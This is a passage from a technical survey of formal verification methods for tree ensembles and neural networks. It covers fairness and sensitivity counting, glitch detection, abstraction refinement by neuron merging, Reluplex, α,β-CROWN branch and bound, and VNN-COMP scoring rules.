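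On models with 100 to 200 trees of depth 6, trained on randomly generated data, SensPB averaged 6 to 16 seconds per feature. A standard SMT encoding exceeded the one-hour limit on all of them. A particle physics model with 100 trees of depth 8 was much harder, and SensPB timed out on some of its features. The gain seems to come from the encoding, because SensPB also used the general solver Z3, and a dedicated solver for such inequalities performed about the same.

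### Violations that resemble real data

A search over the whole input space often finds violations that no user would encounter. For example, Varshney and colleagues show two meaningless blobs that differ in only a few pixels, but a digit model labels one a 3 and the other an 8. Another pair is more informative. The first image looks like a real 3, and after 20 pixels are changed it still resembles a 3, but the model confidently classifies it as an 8.

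Their tool, SViM, steers the search towards the second kind in two ways. It maximises the product of the features' separate frequencies, which favours inputs whose feature values are common in the data, and it excludes parts of the input space that contain little data. An SMT solver helps to work out the exclusions, and a MILP solver searches for the pair. MILP suits this task because it can optimise a score, which is difficult to add to SensPB's encoding.

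The product of frequencies ignores how features depend on each other, so a combination can score well even if its values never occur together. If the search excludes sparse regions and finds no sensitivity, the model may still be sensitive in those regions.

The authors tested SViM on 36 ensembles from 18 datasets, including models with more than two classes.

### Measuring the unfair share of the input space

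*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* presents BoxQTE, which computes the share of inputs that are treated fairly, because a single violation does not show whether unfair treatment is rare or widespread. An input is treated unfairly if the prediction can change when a sensitive feature changes and each other numerical feature changes by at most a set tolerance. Users can restrict the calculation to inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.

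BoxQTE uses Z3 to find two leaf combinations with opposite predictions that are close enough that such a change can move an input from one to the other. It then calculates which part of the first combination's box is affected. Suppose the first box covers incomes from 300 to 600, the second covers incomes from 605 to 800, and the tolerance is 10. Incomes between 595 and 600 in the first box can then reach the second. BoxQTE excludes that pair, searches for another, and merges the affected parts so that it counts no input twice.

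It can stop at any time with valid bounds. Let V be the volume of the input space, L the volume of the boxes already known to have low confidence, C the volume of the confident boxes it has finished checking, and U the unfair volume inside these. Then

(C − U) / (V − L) ≤ fair share ≤ (V − L − U) / (V − L).

The lower bound is the fair share if everything still unchecked is unfair, and the upper bound is the fair share if it is all fair. If V = 100, L = 10, C = 60 and U = 3, the fair share is between 63% and 97%. Checking large boxes first narrows this range faster.

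BoxQTE's boxes are exact from the start, so it does not refine regions step by step. Its uncertainty comes only from boxes it has not yet checked. Methods for neural networks, such as DeepGemini and FairQuant, do use refinement. The BoxQTE paper adapts their common idea to trees in a baseline called CegarQuant, which uses Z3 to check whether a region contains a violation. If there is none, CegarQuant counts the region as fair; otherwise, it splits the region in two. This gives only a lower bound on the share of the input space that is fair.

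The experiments used boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3 for five datasets, with a limit of 10 minutes. The table shows how many settings each method finished, without tolerance and with a tolerance of 10% of each numerical feature's range:

| Method | Finished, no tolerance (of 10) | Finished, 10% tolerance (of 15) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxQTE | 10 | 15 | 131 s |
| CegarQuant, splits at the middle of a random feature | 5 | 0 | 495 s |
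| CegarQuant, splits at the trees' thresholds | 9 | 0 | 228 s |
| CegarQuant, both kinds of split | 6 | 0 | 499 s |

Without a tolerance, refinement at the trees' thresholds worked well and was sometimes faster than BoxQTE. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, it took 5 seconds for gender, compared with 34 for BoxQTE. With a tolerance, it fails because the edge of the unfair area lies some distance from a threshold, as with the income of 595 above. Splitting at thresholds can never isolate that area, and the method eventually runs out of thresholds. The study did not run any method on a neural network, so these results apply only to refinement on trees.

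Changing age alone could alter the prediction on about 8% of the input space for a model that predicts whether a bank's customers will take up an offer, and on 0.04% for a credit model. In an hour, testing tools that only run the model found at most 1,930 such inputs for the credit model, whereas BoxQTE located the unfair region and sampled almost a million inputs from it in 32 seconds. Both percentages weight every combination of feature values equally, even those that few people have.

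The number of box pairs grows steeply with ensemble size. Even with these small models, BoxQTE took more than nine minutes on a dataset about law students when there was a tolerance.

### Counting sensitive cells

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts cells instead of measuring volume. The cells are again those formed by cutting each feature's range at all of its thresholds. The paper's tool, XCount, classifies a cell as sensitive if moving a sensitive feature across at most d thresholds can change the output by more than a chosen gap.

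In one of their examples, two features have two thresholds each, which gives nine cells. Only one pair of neighbouring cells, with outputs −15 and 70, differs by more than the gap of 80, so two of the nine cells (22%) are sensitive. If both features ran from 0 to 10, these two cells would cover 8% of the volume. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could limit sensitivity to 1% of the input space, but the regulator would have to specify whether that means 1% of the cells or 1% of the volume.

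XCount represents trees as algebraic decision diagrams. These are graphs that, like trees, lead from a series of yes-or-no tests to a number, but they store identical parts only once. A single diagram for the whole ensemble soon becomes too large, so XCount divides the problem:

1. It picks two intervals of the sensitive feature that are at most d thresholds apart.
2. It fixes the feature to each interval in turn and removes the branches that become unreachable.
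3. It subtracts the two versions of each tree and adds up the differences. A tree that never tests the sensitive feature contributes nothing.
4. It marks the cells in which the total difference exceeds the gap.

Several pairs of intervals can cover the same cell, so adding their counts would overestimate the total. XCount instead keeps a random sample of the sensitive cells. Before it adds cells from a new pair, it removes any in the sample that the new pair also covers. When the sample becomes too large, XCount discards about half of the cells in it and halves the sampling rate. At the end, it estimates the count by dividing the sample size by the sampling rate. The estimate is within a chosen percentage of the true count with a chosen probability. For an error of 10% and a probability of 90%, the formula limits the sample to about 6,600 cells in the experiments, however many sensitive cells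 there are.

The XCount experiments covered 3,194 problems on models with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB. XCount solved 1,552 problems. Ganak, a general tool for exact counting, solved 721, the approximate counter ApproxMC solved 579, and a method that builds a single large diagram solved 153. Where Ganak provided an exact answer, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. XCount finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds. These models are much smaller than the 800-tree ensembles that SViM handled, since counting all violations is harder than finding one.

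Naik and colleagues also used the counts to compare training settings. On census data, a stronger penalty on large leaf values reduced the number of sensitive cells and barely affected accuracy. Models with different thresholds have different cells, so the researchers pooled the thresholds of all the models they compared. They wrote that they knew of no earlier quantitative work on sensitivity or fairness in tree ensembles. They did not compare XCount with BoxQTE.

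### Glitches

A glitch involves three inputs. Chandra and colleagues illustrate it with a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Formally, the inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ differ in a single feature i, which increases from one to the next. The output at x is either higher than at both of the others or lower than at both, and

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ) ≥ α.

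The largest α for which this holds is the glitch's magnitude. It is high if both jumps are large and close together.

The definition is meant to separate errors from normal behaviour. Some robustness violations are unavoidable, and an output may legitimately rise and then fall over a long range. A reversal over a short range is harder to justify. In a breast cancer model, the predicted risk dropped and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

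A glitch requires two thresholds on the same feature, one between x⁻ and x and one between x and x⁺. Both can belong to the same tree. For example, a tree that outputs 1 for feature values up to 2, 0 from 2 to 5, and 1 above 5 has a glitch by itself. The paper wrongly states that the thresholds must belong to different trees, but this does not affect the search, which does not impose that condition.

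The tool, Vikriti, uses three copies of the ensemble and looks for cases where the predicted class changes and then changes back. With a minimum magnitude of 0.001, the MILP solver Gurobi found glitches in all 15 models. That threshold is very low, since two jumps of 0.001 across the entire range of a feature that runs from 0 to 1 would be enough. The largest glitch found in each model had a magnitude between 0.001 and 2.66.

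Gurobi was much faster than Z3 on these problems. On one of the diabetes models, it averaged 0.78 seconds per feature and Z3 took 1,149. On ten of the 15 models, Z3 did not settle a single feature within 5,000 seconds.

Chandra and colleagues also searched close to test inputs, which took less than a second per input. For one classifier, they found 34 glitches, while another verifier found 258 robustness violations around 2,200 test inputs. In 35 of those violations, nearby training examples belonged to both classes, so a boundary there was expected. In 137, all the nearby examples had the same label, which made a boundary there suspicious. Since the search found only 34 glitches, most of these 137 violations were not glitches, and a search for glitches alone would miss them.

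In both digit models, the local search found no glitches, although the global search found them in about 250 features of each model. Some glitches may be wider than the small neighbourhoods the local search covered. Others may occur only in images that look nothing like digits, like the blobs that Varshney and colleagues found.

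## Neural networks: merging neurons and undoing the merge

Most of the verifiers described so far keep the trained model as it is and approximate its output, but some neural network verifiers simplify the model itself. They merge similar neurons, the network's basic units, to form a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output stays below a limit, so does the original's. If it exceeds the limit on an input where the original's does not, the verifier undoes some merges and tries again.

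### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. In the hidden layers, between the input and the output, the neuron then applies an activation function to this sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

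ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its sum on unchanged. A network with n such neurons has up to 2^n combinations of these two states, just as a tree ensemble has many leaf combinations. An ensemble's output is constant for each leaf combination, but a network's output still varies with the input when every neuron's state is fixed, so a verifier must check more than one value per combination. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete.

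### Counterexample-guided refinement

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, developed the general method for systems that move between a finite number of states, such as computer chips. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so they let one abstract state stand for many real ones:

1. Build an abstract system. It can move from one abstract state to another if any real state in the first can move to any real state in the second.
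2. Check the property on the abstract system. If it holds there, it holds for the real system.
3. Otherwise, test whether the real system can follow the counterexample. If it can, report the violation.
4. If it can't, the counterexample is spurious. Split an abstract state at the point where the real system stops following it, so that this counterexample disappears, and return to step 2.

One example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to prove is that the light always turns red again. Suppose the abstract system merges green and yellow into a state called "go". Because green can change to yellow, "go" can change to itself, and the abstract light could stay on "go" forever. The real light can't do this, and separating green from yellow proves the property.

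Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest split that removes a counterexample is NP-hard, so they used a fast heuristic. They tested the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements), which two existing checkers had failed to verify. The method abstracted 144 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a subtle error. It is also used to verify programs, and Jhala and Majumdar (2009) cover it in their survey *Software Model Checking*.

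### The first use on a neural network

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this idea to a network with three hidden neurons. The network predicted the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. All training positions lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and a prediction outside this range counted as unsafe.

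The neurons used the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r)) instead of ReLU. To encode it for a solver, Pulina and Tacchella covered its curve with boxes of width p. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, so a box of height p/4 is tall enough to contain the curve across that width. Narrower boxes follow the curve more closely, but the solver must handle more of them.

Whenever the solver found a counterexample, they ran the real network on it. If the counterexample was spurious, they divided p by 1.1 and tried again. This narrowed every box, wherever the counterexample lay, so they called the refinement "triggered" by the counterexample rather than guided by it.

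The network broke the intended limits of ±0.35 metres and also limits of ±0.55. The tightest limits proved were ±0.575, which took 11 rounds and 6 seconds. Limits of ±0.6 took one round and less than a second. Starting with a precise abstraction was a poor strategy because it made solving much slower. For limits of ±0.65, solving took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005, although the coarsest abstraction was already enough for the proof.

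Spurious counterexamples were also useful as training data. Adding two of them to the training set, with the correct positions from a simulator, produced a network with provable limits of ±0.355. Networks trained with a random example in place of the second one had looser limits, from ±0.4 to ±0.56.

### Merging neurons without lowering the output

Pulina and Tacchella simplified the activation function but kept every neuron. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) reduces the number of neurons instead. Its method proves that the output of a single-output network never exceeds a limit c. Adding a few neurons puts many other properties, including robustness, into this form.

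To merge neurons safely, the method has to know whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the output. One neuron can do both through different connections, so the method first divides it into copies. The copies compute the same value, but each keeps only some of the outgoing connections. Every copy then has two labels:

- **pos** or **neg**: its outgoing weights are all positive or all negative.
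- **inc** or **dec**: raising its value raises or lowers the network's output.

Splitting a neuron produces at most four copies and does not change the network's output. Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and have the same labels. Each outgoing weight of the merged neuron is the sum of the two original weights. Each incoming weight is the larger of the two for inc neurons, whose higher values raise the output, and the smaller for dec neurons, whose higher values lower it. The merged neuron's value is therefore at least as high as either original value for inc neurons and at most as high for dec neurons, so merging cannot lower the output.

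This argument requires the values from the previous layer to be nonnegative, because increasing a weight lowers its product with a negative value. ReLU outputs are always nonnegative, but a network's inputs may not be. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals 1 at x = −1, while the merged version, 2·ReLU(x), equals 0. The paper states its guarantee for every input, but for merges in the first hidden layer, the guarantee holds only when the inputs are nonnegative. Shifting each input's range to start at zero and adjusting the biases to match fixes this.

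Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x).

The property to prove is that the output is at most 3.5. Both neurons raise the output, so they can merge. The larger incoming weight is 2, and the outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network computes 2·ReLU(2x). At x = 1 this gives 4, which exceeds the limit. The original network outputs 3 there, so the counterexample is spurious. Undoing the merge restores the original network, whose output never exceeds 3, so the property holds. If the limit had been 4.5, the merged network would have been enough to prove the property without refinement.

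### Choosing which merge to undo

In a larger network, Elboher and colleagues use the spurious counterexample to help choose which neuron to separate from its group. They run it through the original and merged networks and, for each original neuron, calculate the difference between its value and the merged neuron's. They multiply this by the largest difference between the two neurons' incoming weights, then separate the neuron with the highest product.

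Suppose the example has a third neuron, ReLU(1.8x), and the limit is 5.5. Merging all three neurons gives 3·ReLU(2x), which reaches 6 at x = 1, while the real output is 4.8. The scores at x = 1 are

| Neuron | Weight difference | Value difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(1.8x) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Separating ReLU(x) gives 2·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x), which is at most 5. The proof succeeds with two neurons instead of three because the other two original neurons were similar enough to stay merged.

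The loop ends because there are only finitely many merges to undo. Once all of them are undone, the network is exact, so the method is sound and complete if the solver is. However, this final network contains the extra copies, so it can have up to four times as many hidden neurons as the original.

### The experiments on aircraft collision avoidance

Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, an SMT-based solver for neural networks, with and without merging. They tested it on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, and 310 in total. The time limit was 20 hours per query:

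| | Two properties per network | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time, with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average neurons in the final network, with merging | 385 | 104 |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved, and the times count only the solver's work. Merging made typical robustness queries hundreds of times faster to solve, but left 88 more robustness queries unsolved. One likely reason is that a hard query goes through many rounds, and the solver starts over on a larger network each time. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) reduces this repeated work by reusing what the solver derived from the smaller network.

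For the first group of queries, the final networks were on average larger than the originals, yet the solver was much faster. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged.

They also compared two ways to build the initial merged network. One merges as many neurons as possible, leaving at most four per hidden layer. The other stops merging as soon as the property fails on any of a set of sample inputs. They expected the second method to save time, but the first was almost always faster.

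### Merging neurons with similar values in CORA

Two neurons with the same labels can still have very different values, and merging them makes the network inaccurate. *DeepAbstract* (2020) instead merges neurons that behave alike on a dataset, but this similarity alone proves nothing about other inputs. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) reports that 80% to 90% of the neurons remained when DeepAbstract had to guarantee its error bounds.

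Ladner and Althoff compare neurons over the whole input region that the property covers. Their method extends CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for formal verification, and works through the network layer by layer:

1. Compute an interval that contains each neuron's output for every input in the region.
2. Group neurons whose intervals all lie within a chosen tolerance of the same value.
3. Delete the grouped neurons. For each neuron in the next layer, multiply the deleted neurons' intervals by the connecting weights, and add the result to the bias.

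This turns the biases into intervals. The reduced network is sound because these intervals always contain the deleted neurons' real contribution. The method works for ReLU, the logistic function and any other activation function that acts on each neuron separately.

In the two-neuron example, ReLU(2x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x) in [0, 1]. If the tolerance is wide enough to group them, deleting both gives an output interval of [0, 3], which proves the limit of 3.5 at once. But deleting them loses the information that both depend on x. If the output were ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), deleting both would give [−1, 2], although the true maximum is 1. The method of Elboher and colleagues would not merge the two neurons in that case, because one raises the output and the other lowers it.

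CORA refines the reduced network without using counterexamples. It starts with a very small share of the neurons and increases the share if the output bound is too loose. A share of 100% restores the original network. CORA bounds the output of each reduced network with zonotopes, which are convex shapes that, unlike boxes, can represent how values vary together. These bounds are also approximate, so a query can remain undecided even with all the neurons.

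On handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, three networks kept only 5% to 15% of their neurons, and CORA still verified all the sampled images. Wider tolerances remove more neurons but can prevent a proof. For a network with six layers of 200 logistic neurons and ε = 0.005, a tolerance of 0.1 left 24% of the neurons, and proofs succeeded for 69% of the images that could be verified using the full network. A tolerance of 0.005 left 42% of the neurons and lost no proofs.

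The saving was smaller on ACAS Xu. In one example, the reduced network kept 61% of its neurons, and verification took 4.21 seconds instead of 7.38. CORA also split the input region there, but it needed to reduce the network only once, because intervals that are valid for the whole region are valid for every part of it.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses this kind of reduction to find explanations that guarantee a prediction, similar to those that VoTE computes for trees. Refinement keeps more neurons, but this does not always make the network more precise, because the program may also merge neurons that were separate before. The paper therefore allows a refined network to merge only neurons that were already merged in the coarser one.

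CORA does not always merge neurons. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the CORA team describes its entry as a combination of zonotopes and splitting and does not mention merging.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can have bugs even if its method is sound, so the answer "no counterexample exists" should come with a proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that Marabou can produce such a proof as a tree. Each branching point records how the solver divided the problem into cases, and each leaf holds numbers that prove that the linear constraints in that case contradict each other. A separate, simpler program can then check the tree.

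Such a proof is not enough if the solver worked on a merged network, because the merge itself could be wrong. Suppose a bug makes the verifier use the smaller incoming weight in the two-neuron example. The merged network is then 2·ReLU(x), which never exceeds 2. Marabou could give a valid proof that the merged network's output stays below 2.5, even though the original network's output reaches 3.

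Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore require a proof with two parts:

- The merged network has no counterexample in the region.
- If the merged network has no counterexample in the region, neither has the original.

For the second part, they formalised CORA's reduction as one rule for each layer. The checker takes the original network, the reduced one and the input region. It checks that the remaining neurons have their original weights, and that each interval added to a bias covers what the deleted neurons could contribute. The original output therefore always lies within the reduced network's output set. Choosing which neurons to merge is not part of the checker's job, and it can use exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors.

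Marabou normally requires each bias to be a single number. An interval bias can be encoded as two inequalities, one for each end, or as an additional input that ranges over the interval. The procedure first verifies the reduced network without recording a proof and refines it if necessary. It generates both parts of the proof only after the solver finds that no counterexample exists, which avoids wasted work in earlier rounds.

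The paper predicts that proofs about smaller networks will be shorter, since a proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. It gives no measurements of proof size or checking time because the method had not yet been implemented at publication.

### How this differs from refinement on trees

VoTE keeps all the trees and simplifies only their combined output. It needs no solver because splitting the input region eventually makes its interval bound exact. Merging neurons simplifies the model itself, but a verifier must still work out what the smaller model can output. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz use Marabou for this, and CORA uses zonotopes.

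Merging trees, as Chen and colleagues do, tightens the bound but can increase the number of nodes, whereas merging neurons makes the network smaller and the bound looser. A closer tree counterpart to neuron merging is the method in *Optimization of Tree Ensembles*, which cuts trees off at a chosen depth and gives the simplified ensemble to a MILP solver.

Neural network verifiers can also leave the network intact and split the problem into cases. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses spurious counterexamples to choose those splits.

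## Neural networks: case splitting and linear bounds, and the competition results to 2026

Verifiers that keep the whole network must handle its ReLU neurons, each of which is either active (it passes its sum on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Fixing the state of every neuron turns the network into a linear function, which is easy to check. Complete verifiers avoid checking most of the exponentially many combinations of states in two main ways. Reluplex and its successor Marabou extend an SMT solver so that it decides a neuron's state only when necessary. Branch-and-bound tools such as α,β-CROWN bound the network's output above and below with linear functions, and split a neuron into its two states where the bounds are too loose.

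### Reluplex and Marabou

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Simplex starts with values that may break some of the limits and repairs them one at a time. It can handle a network's weights and biases, but not its ReLUs, which aren't linear. An ordinary SMT solver can treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases, but it often has to check so many combinations that it can verify only very small networks.

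Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, b for the sum it receives and f for the value it passes on, and lets them disagree for a while:

1. Start with values that satisfy all the equations.
2. Look for a variable outside its limits, or a neuron where f differs from ReLU(b).
3. Repair it by changing one variable and adjusting others so that the equations still hold. This may break something elsewhere.
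4. If nothing is left to repair, the values describe a real counterexample. If some limit is impossible to repair, there is none.
5. If the repairs lead nowhere, split a neuron. Assume first that it is active and then that it is inactive, and examine each case separately.

For example, a solver can check whether y = ReLU(x) − x can reach 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Let b be the neuron's input and f its output, so b = x and y = f − b. The solver starts with all values at 0, which makes y too low. Raising f to 0.5 fixes y, but f is now wrong because ReLU(0) is 0. Setting f back to 0 while keeping y at 0.5 forces b down to −0.5. All the constraints now hold, so the solver has found the answer, x = −0.5, without having to guess whether the neuron is active.

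Limits on some variables can also determine a neuron's state. Suppose we ask whether y can be −0.1 or lower. Since b = f − y and f is never negative, b must be at least 0.1. The neuron is therefore active, so y must equal 0, which contradicts the assumption. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which made the search space at least ten times smaller. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) points out that some splits may still be necessary to guarantee that the procedure ends.

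Earlier specialised tools had verified only very small networks, such as ones with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex proved properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each. Its developers' work led to the Marabou solver, which Elboher and colleagues later combined with neuron merging.

### Why intervals are not enough for networks

In the example, y is 0 when x is positive and −x when x is negative, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) by [0, 1] and x by [−1, 1], which gives [−1, 2] for y = ReLU(x) − x. Splitting the neuron into its two states makes the bound exact only in the inactive case. In the active case, both terms equal x and cancel, but interval arithmetic still gives [−1, 1] because it treats them as independent.

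Cutting the input range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds slowly. On a piece of [0, 1] with width w, the interval for y is [−w, w]. Proving that y stays above −0.1 on all of [0, 1] therefore takes at least 11 pieces, and no number of pieces is enough to prove that y is never negative.

Trees don't have this problem, because their outputs are constant on a fully split region and adding constants loses no precision. This is why VoTE needs only interval bounds.

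### Linear bounds and their slopes

Linear bounds keep track of the shared input. For x between −1 and 1,

x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.

Subtracting x from all three parts gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x. The right-hand side is at most 1, so the bounds give the exact range [0, 1] without splitting.

The constant 0 is also a valid lower bound on ReLU(x), but it gives only y ≥ −x, which can be as low as −1. In general, any line αx with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, and the choice of α matters:

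| Function | Lower bound with α = 0 | With α = 0.5 | With α = 1 | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x) − 0.5x | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| ReLU(x) − x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

No single slope is best for all three functions. In a large network, the best slope for one neuron depends on the weights that follow it and on the slopes of other neurons. α-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes in small steps in the direction that raises the lower bound on the output. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so α-CROWN can stop at any point.

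The tightest upper line, by contrast, is fixed by the range of the neuron's sum z. If z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which connects the ReLU's values at z = l and z = u.

To prove a property of a whole network, the verifier looks for a lower bound on a margin, such as the score of the correct class minus the score of another class:

1. Compute a range for each neuron's sum over the input region. A neuron whose range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no approximation. The others are called unstable.
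2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
3. Replace each unstable neuron by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. Continue backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain.
4. Find the minimum of the resulting linear function over the input box. For each input, this takes the lower end of its range if the weight is positive and the upper end otherwise.

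If the minimum is positive, the property holds. Otherwise, the lines may simply be too loose.

### Branch and bound on neurons

Suppose the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), again with x between −1 and 1, and the property is that it stays above −0.1. The real output is never negative, so the property holds. The lower line for the first neuron is αx and the upper line for the second is 0.25x + 0.25, so the lower bound on the output is αx − 0.25x − 0.25. The best slope is α = 0.25, which gives a bound of −0.25, too low to prove the property.

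Splitting the first neuron into its two states is enough:

- If x is negative, both neurons are inactive and the output is 0.
- If x is 0 or more, the first neuron outputs x. The second neuron's sum now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its upper line is 0.5x. The output is at least x − 0.5x, which is never negative.

The linear bounds are the abstraction, and splitting is the refinement. Each split removes the error at one neuron and often tightens the bounds at others. The method is complete because the tool can keep splitting until every neuron has a fixed state. Without any splits, it is an incomplete verifier.

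VoTE cuts the input region into boxes, whereas a split on a neuron usually imposes a condition involving many input variables. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method for using such conditions in the bound. If a split requires z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from a lower bound, with β ≥ 0, cannot raise it on any input that meets the condition, so the result is still a valid lower bound and often a better one. For example, the bound 2x has a minimum of −2 on [−1, 1]. If the split requires x ≥ 0, subtracting 2x raises the minimum to 0. For networks with only a few inputs, tools may split the input ranges instead of neurons.

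Several tools combine this approach with ideas from general solvers. α,β-CROWN can add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude some impossible behaviours, and can pass smaller networks to a MILP solver. NeuralSAT combines bounds on the network with the conflict learning that SMT solvers use.

### Why these lines do not carry over directly to trees

A ReLU is continuous, whereas a tree's output jumps at every threshold that separates different leaf values. In the three-tree example, Tree 1 falls from 3 to −1 at x1 = 5, and Tree 2 rises from −2 to 2 at the same point. A line that stays below Tree 1 can be no higher than −1 at x1 = 5, because the tree outputs −1 just above it. A line below Tree 2 can be no higher than −2 there. Whatever their slopes, the two lines add up to at most −3 at x1 = 5. This is no better than the interval bound, although the trees' outputs always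 add up to 1.

The MILP relaxation avoids this because it is linear in the comparison "x1 ≤ 5", which both trees share, instead of in x1 itself.

Bounds that are linear in the inputs can help if the thresholds are far apart. Suppose x lies in [4, 6], one tree's output rises from 0 to 1 at 4.1, and another's falls from 1 to 0 at 5.9. The lines (x − 4.1)/1.9 and (5.9 − x)/1.9 are lower bounds on the two outputs and add up to about 0.95. The true minimum of the trees' sum is 1, and the interval bound is 0. But trees in an ensemble often split on the same features at nearby thresholds, where linear bounds are least useful.

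### Using counterexamples to choose the split

Branch-and-bound tools need a rule for choosing which neuron to split. Common rules estimate how much each split would improve the bound. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, published in March 2026, proposes a rule called DRG-BaB that also accounts for where the proof failed.

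When the lower bound is negative, the method takes the input x* at which the linear function reaches its minimum. This costs almost nothing because the bound computation has already produced the weights. If the real network violates the property at x*, the search is over. Otherwise, x* is a spurious counterexample, and the method gives each unstable neuron a score:

(size of the neuron's weight in the bound) × (gap between its upper line and the ReLU at x*).

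Neurons with positive weights score zero. For these, the bound uses the lower line, whose slope the tool can adjust without splitting.

An example adapted from the paper shows how this differs from choosing the neuron with the widest range. Suppose neuron A's sum ranges from −2 to 18 and neuron B's from −4 to 4, and both have a weight of −1. At x*, A's sum is 8 and B's is 0. A's upper line is then at 9, which is 1 above A's ReLU output, and B's is at 2, which is 2 above B's output. The method therefore splits B, although A has a much wider range.

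The experiments added this rule to α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR, which estimates the improvement from each split, and FSB, which tries out candidate splits before choosing one. The averages per property were:

| Image classifier | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, DRG-BaB | Branches, FSB | Seconds, BaBSR | Seconds, DRG-BaB | Seconds, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
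| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.7 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

The new rule was fastest on one of the four networks, and FSB was fastest on the other three. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB took no longer than BaBSR on 93% of the properties, but a few hard ones raised its average.

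Further tests suggest that the choice of x* is not the main reason the method works. Measuring the gap at the centre of the region instead of at x* increased the average number of branches from 8 to 11 on the Deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide network. Taking the weights from the real network's gradient instead of from the linear bound led to over 300,000 branches on the Deep network. Ignoring the lower lines reduced the average on the Base network from 43,855 branches to 578, on properties that both versions solved.

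### How the competition works

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the July 2026 round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and most teams choose a machine with a graphics processor.

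A correct proof or a valid counterexample scores 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's total only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. For each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Since 2025, tools have received no extra points for answering faster within the time limit.

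The people who propose a benchmark set its time limits. In 2026, these averaged between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per problem in the regular track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. The limits within one benchmark should total at most six hours, but two benchmarks exceeded this.

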